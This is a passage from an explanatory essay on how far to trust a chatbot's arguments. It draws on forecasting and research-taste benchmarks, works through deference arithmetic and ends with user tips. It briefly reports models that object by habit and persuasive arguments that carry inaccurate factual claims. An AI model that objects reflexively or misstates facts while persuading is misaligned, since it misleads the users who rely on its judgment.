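Habitual objections make a chatbot's disagreement weaker evidence in the same way. If the model objects automatically half the time and otherwise judges with 80% accuracy, it will object to 90% of wrong conclusions and 60% of right ones. An objection should then lower the user's confidence from 70% to 61%, rather than to the 37% that would be warranted if the model always judged with 80% accuracy. *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I’m Wrong* points out that a critic told to find flaws will find them in strong and weak proposals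 alike.

Goedecke writes that a model suggested changing the order of three steps in an argument he was drafting. When he did so and showed the result to a fresh copy of the same model, it sometimes recommended the original order. If a model objects to both orders, its objections are not evidence that either one is better.

### How reliable the model is on the subject

The 80% in these calculations is invented, and the real figure depends heavily on the subject. Forecasting is one of the few areas where researchers track accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of ten professional forecasters and ten leading AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie (p = 0.935), after leading by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

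Four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points worse than the professionals. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot who will win an election may get a much worse forecast than the best bots would give.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate test against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Alexander, who refuses to be argued into a new theory of the Bronze Age, published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in the same month, July 2026. These positions are consistent because trusting a track record doesn't require judging an argument. But the record has to be fair. Alexander notes that even a perfect score means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so forecasters can only be ranked against one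 another.

Models have done much worse at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The test has 92 pairs, chosen partly because the researchers felt strongly about their answers. The paper estimates that an experienced researcher would match the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time and the worst about 41%, while guessing would match it 50% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the best model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

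The answer key consists of experts' preferences, so a model could disagree with it and be right. But someone who wants to know which of two proposals good researchers would favour learns very little from these models, because even 60% agreement with the key gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

A closely related task gives nearly the opposite result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments, see the results and try again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts with less than half the computing power, although its true advantage could plausibly be very small. This may be because a model can use experimental results to correct its mistakes as it works, while a judge of written proposals gets no such feedback.

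In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The description "good at research" is therefore too broad to use in deciding how much to trust a model's answer.

A chatbot's general ranking doesn't settle how much its arguments should count either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its index of general ability.

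For many everyday questions, nobody has measured how reliable chatbots are. A user who often asks about the same subject can keep a record of which answers later turned out to be right. Such a record can't help with disagreements about values, because they have no right answer. In those cases, the calculation applies only to the facts on which the choice depends.

### Deferring, refusing, and the cost of each

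Deferring to a model is most justified when it has a better record than the person asking. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, participants would have done better by copying Claude's answers than by judging its arguments if Claude was right more than about 76% of the time.

People usually know more about some questions than others. Suppose someone faces 100 questions, each with two possible answers. They have a 90% chance of being right on each question in one half and can only guess on the other half, so alone they get 70 right on average. A model is right 80% of the time on both halves.

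| What the person does | Right answers if the model is 80% accurate | Right answers if it is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 70 | 70 |
| Always copies the model | 80 | 60 |
| Copies the model only when guessing | 85 | 75 |

Copying the chatbot's answer only when guessing does best in both columns, and it loses less if the person has overestimated the model. In general, when a model that is right 80% of the time disagrees with someone, they should switch to its answer if they are less than 80% confident in their own, and keep their own if they are more confident. This works only if people know when they are guessing, and the puzzle experiments suggest that access to a chatbot can make them overconfident.

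Deference has other disadvantages. Someone who copies an answer repeats mistakes they could have caught, and may not know what to do when circumstances change, because they never learned why the answer was right. People who all consult the same model will make the same mistakes.

A person who refuses to update doesn't need to estimate the model's accuracy, and is protected from whoever wrote its instructions. Refusing causes only a small error when the likelihood ratio is near 1. In the first example, the correct change was only from 70% to 67%. Refusing is sensible when the person didn't ask for the argument, doesn't know the field, and the argument is against a conclusion that most experts accept.

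When the evidence is better, people lose more right answers by refusing to change their minds. A person who always keeps their own answer gets 6 fewer right answers in 100 than someone who accepts every convincing argument at a ratio of 3, and 10 fewer than someone who copies a model that is right 80% of the time.

People can also be selective about which chatbot arguments they discount. A writer might accept a chatbot's help with an essay, then dismiss its rebuttal because chatbots can argue anything, even though the same objection applies to the help. Karpathy's confidence after four hours also came from a model arguing for an assigned side, so if he was right to discount the rebuttal, he should have discounted that confidence too. On this reasoning, he should have returned to roughly what he thought before he opened the chatbot, adjusted for any facts from either side that he could confirm.

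### What a user can do

A user can get stronger evidence from a chatbot by asking for its opinion before revealing their own. This works best in a new conversation, with wording that doesn't favour either answer. For example, a writer could give the model a draft without saying who wrote it, and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They can then ask separately for the best case against the conclusion and treat it as a source of points to check, since the model would have written one whether or not the evidence supported the conclusion.

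Checking a chatbot's claims matters because an argument often depends on several of them. In the British political experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. If errors are independent, an argument that needs three claims has all three right only 53% of the time. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, which lowers the chance of getting all three right to 24%.

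The user doesn't have to check every claim. *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I'm Wrong* suggests asking which claims the conclusion depends on and what evidence would change it. The user can then look those up somewhere other than the chatbot. A claim that holds up is evidence, however the chatbot came to mention it. True claims can still mislead, so the user should also look for the most important fact on the other side that the argument left out.

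Waiting also helps because much of the shift in political attitudes faded within weeks or months, so a decision made straight after a conversation may rest on an opinion that won't last. A delay gives the person time to think of objections and ask someone who knows the subject. But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so a return to the old opinion doesn't show that it was right. It helps to write down the one or two reasons that seemed decisive and reread them after a few days. Waiting is most useful before decisions that are hard to undo, such as resigning from a job, whereas someone persuaded to exercise in the evening can try it right away.
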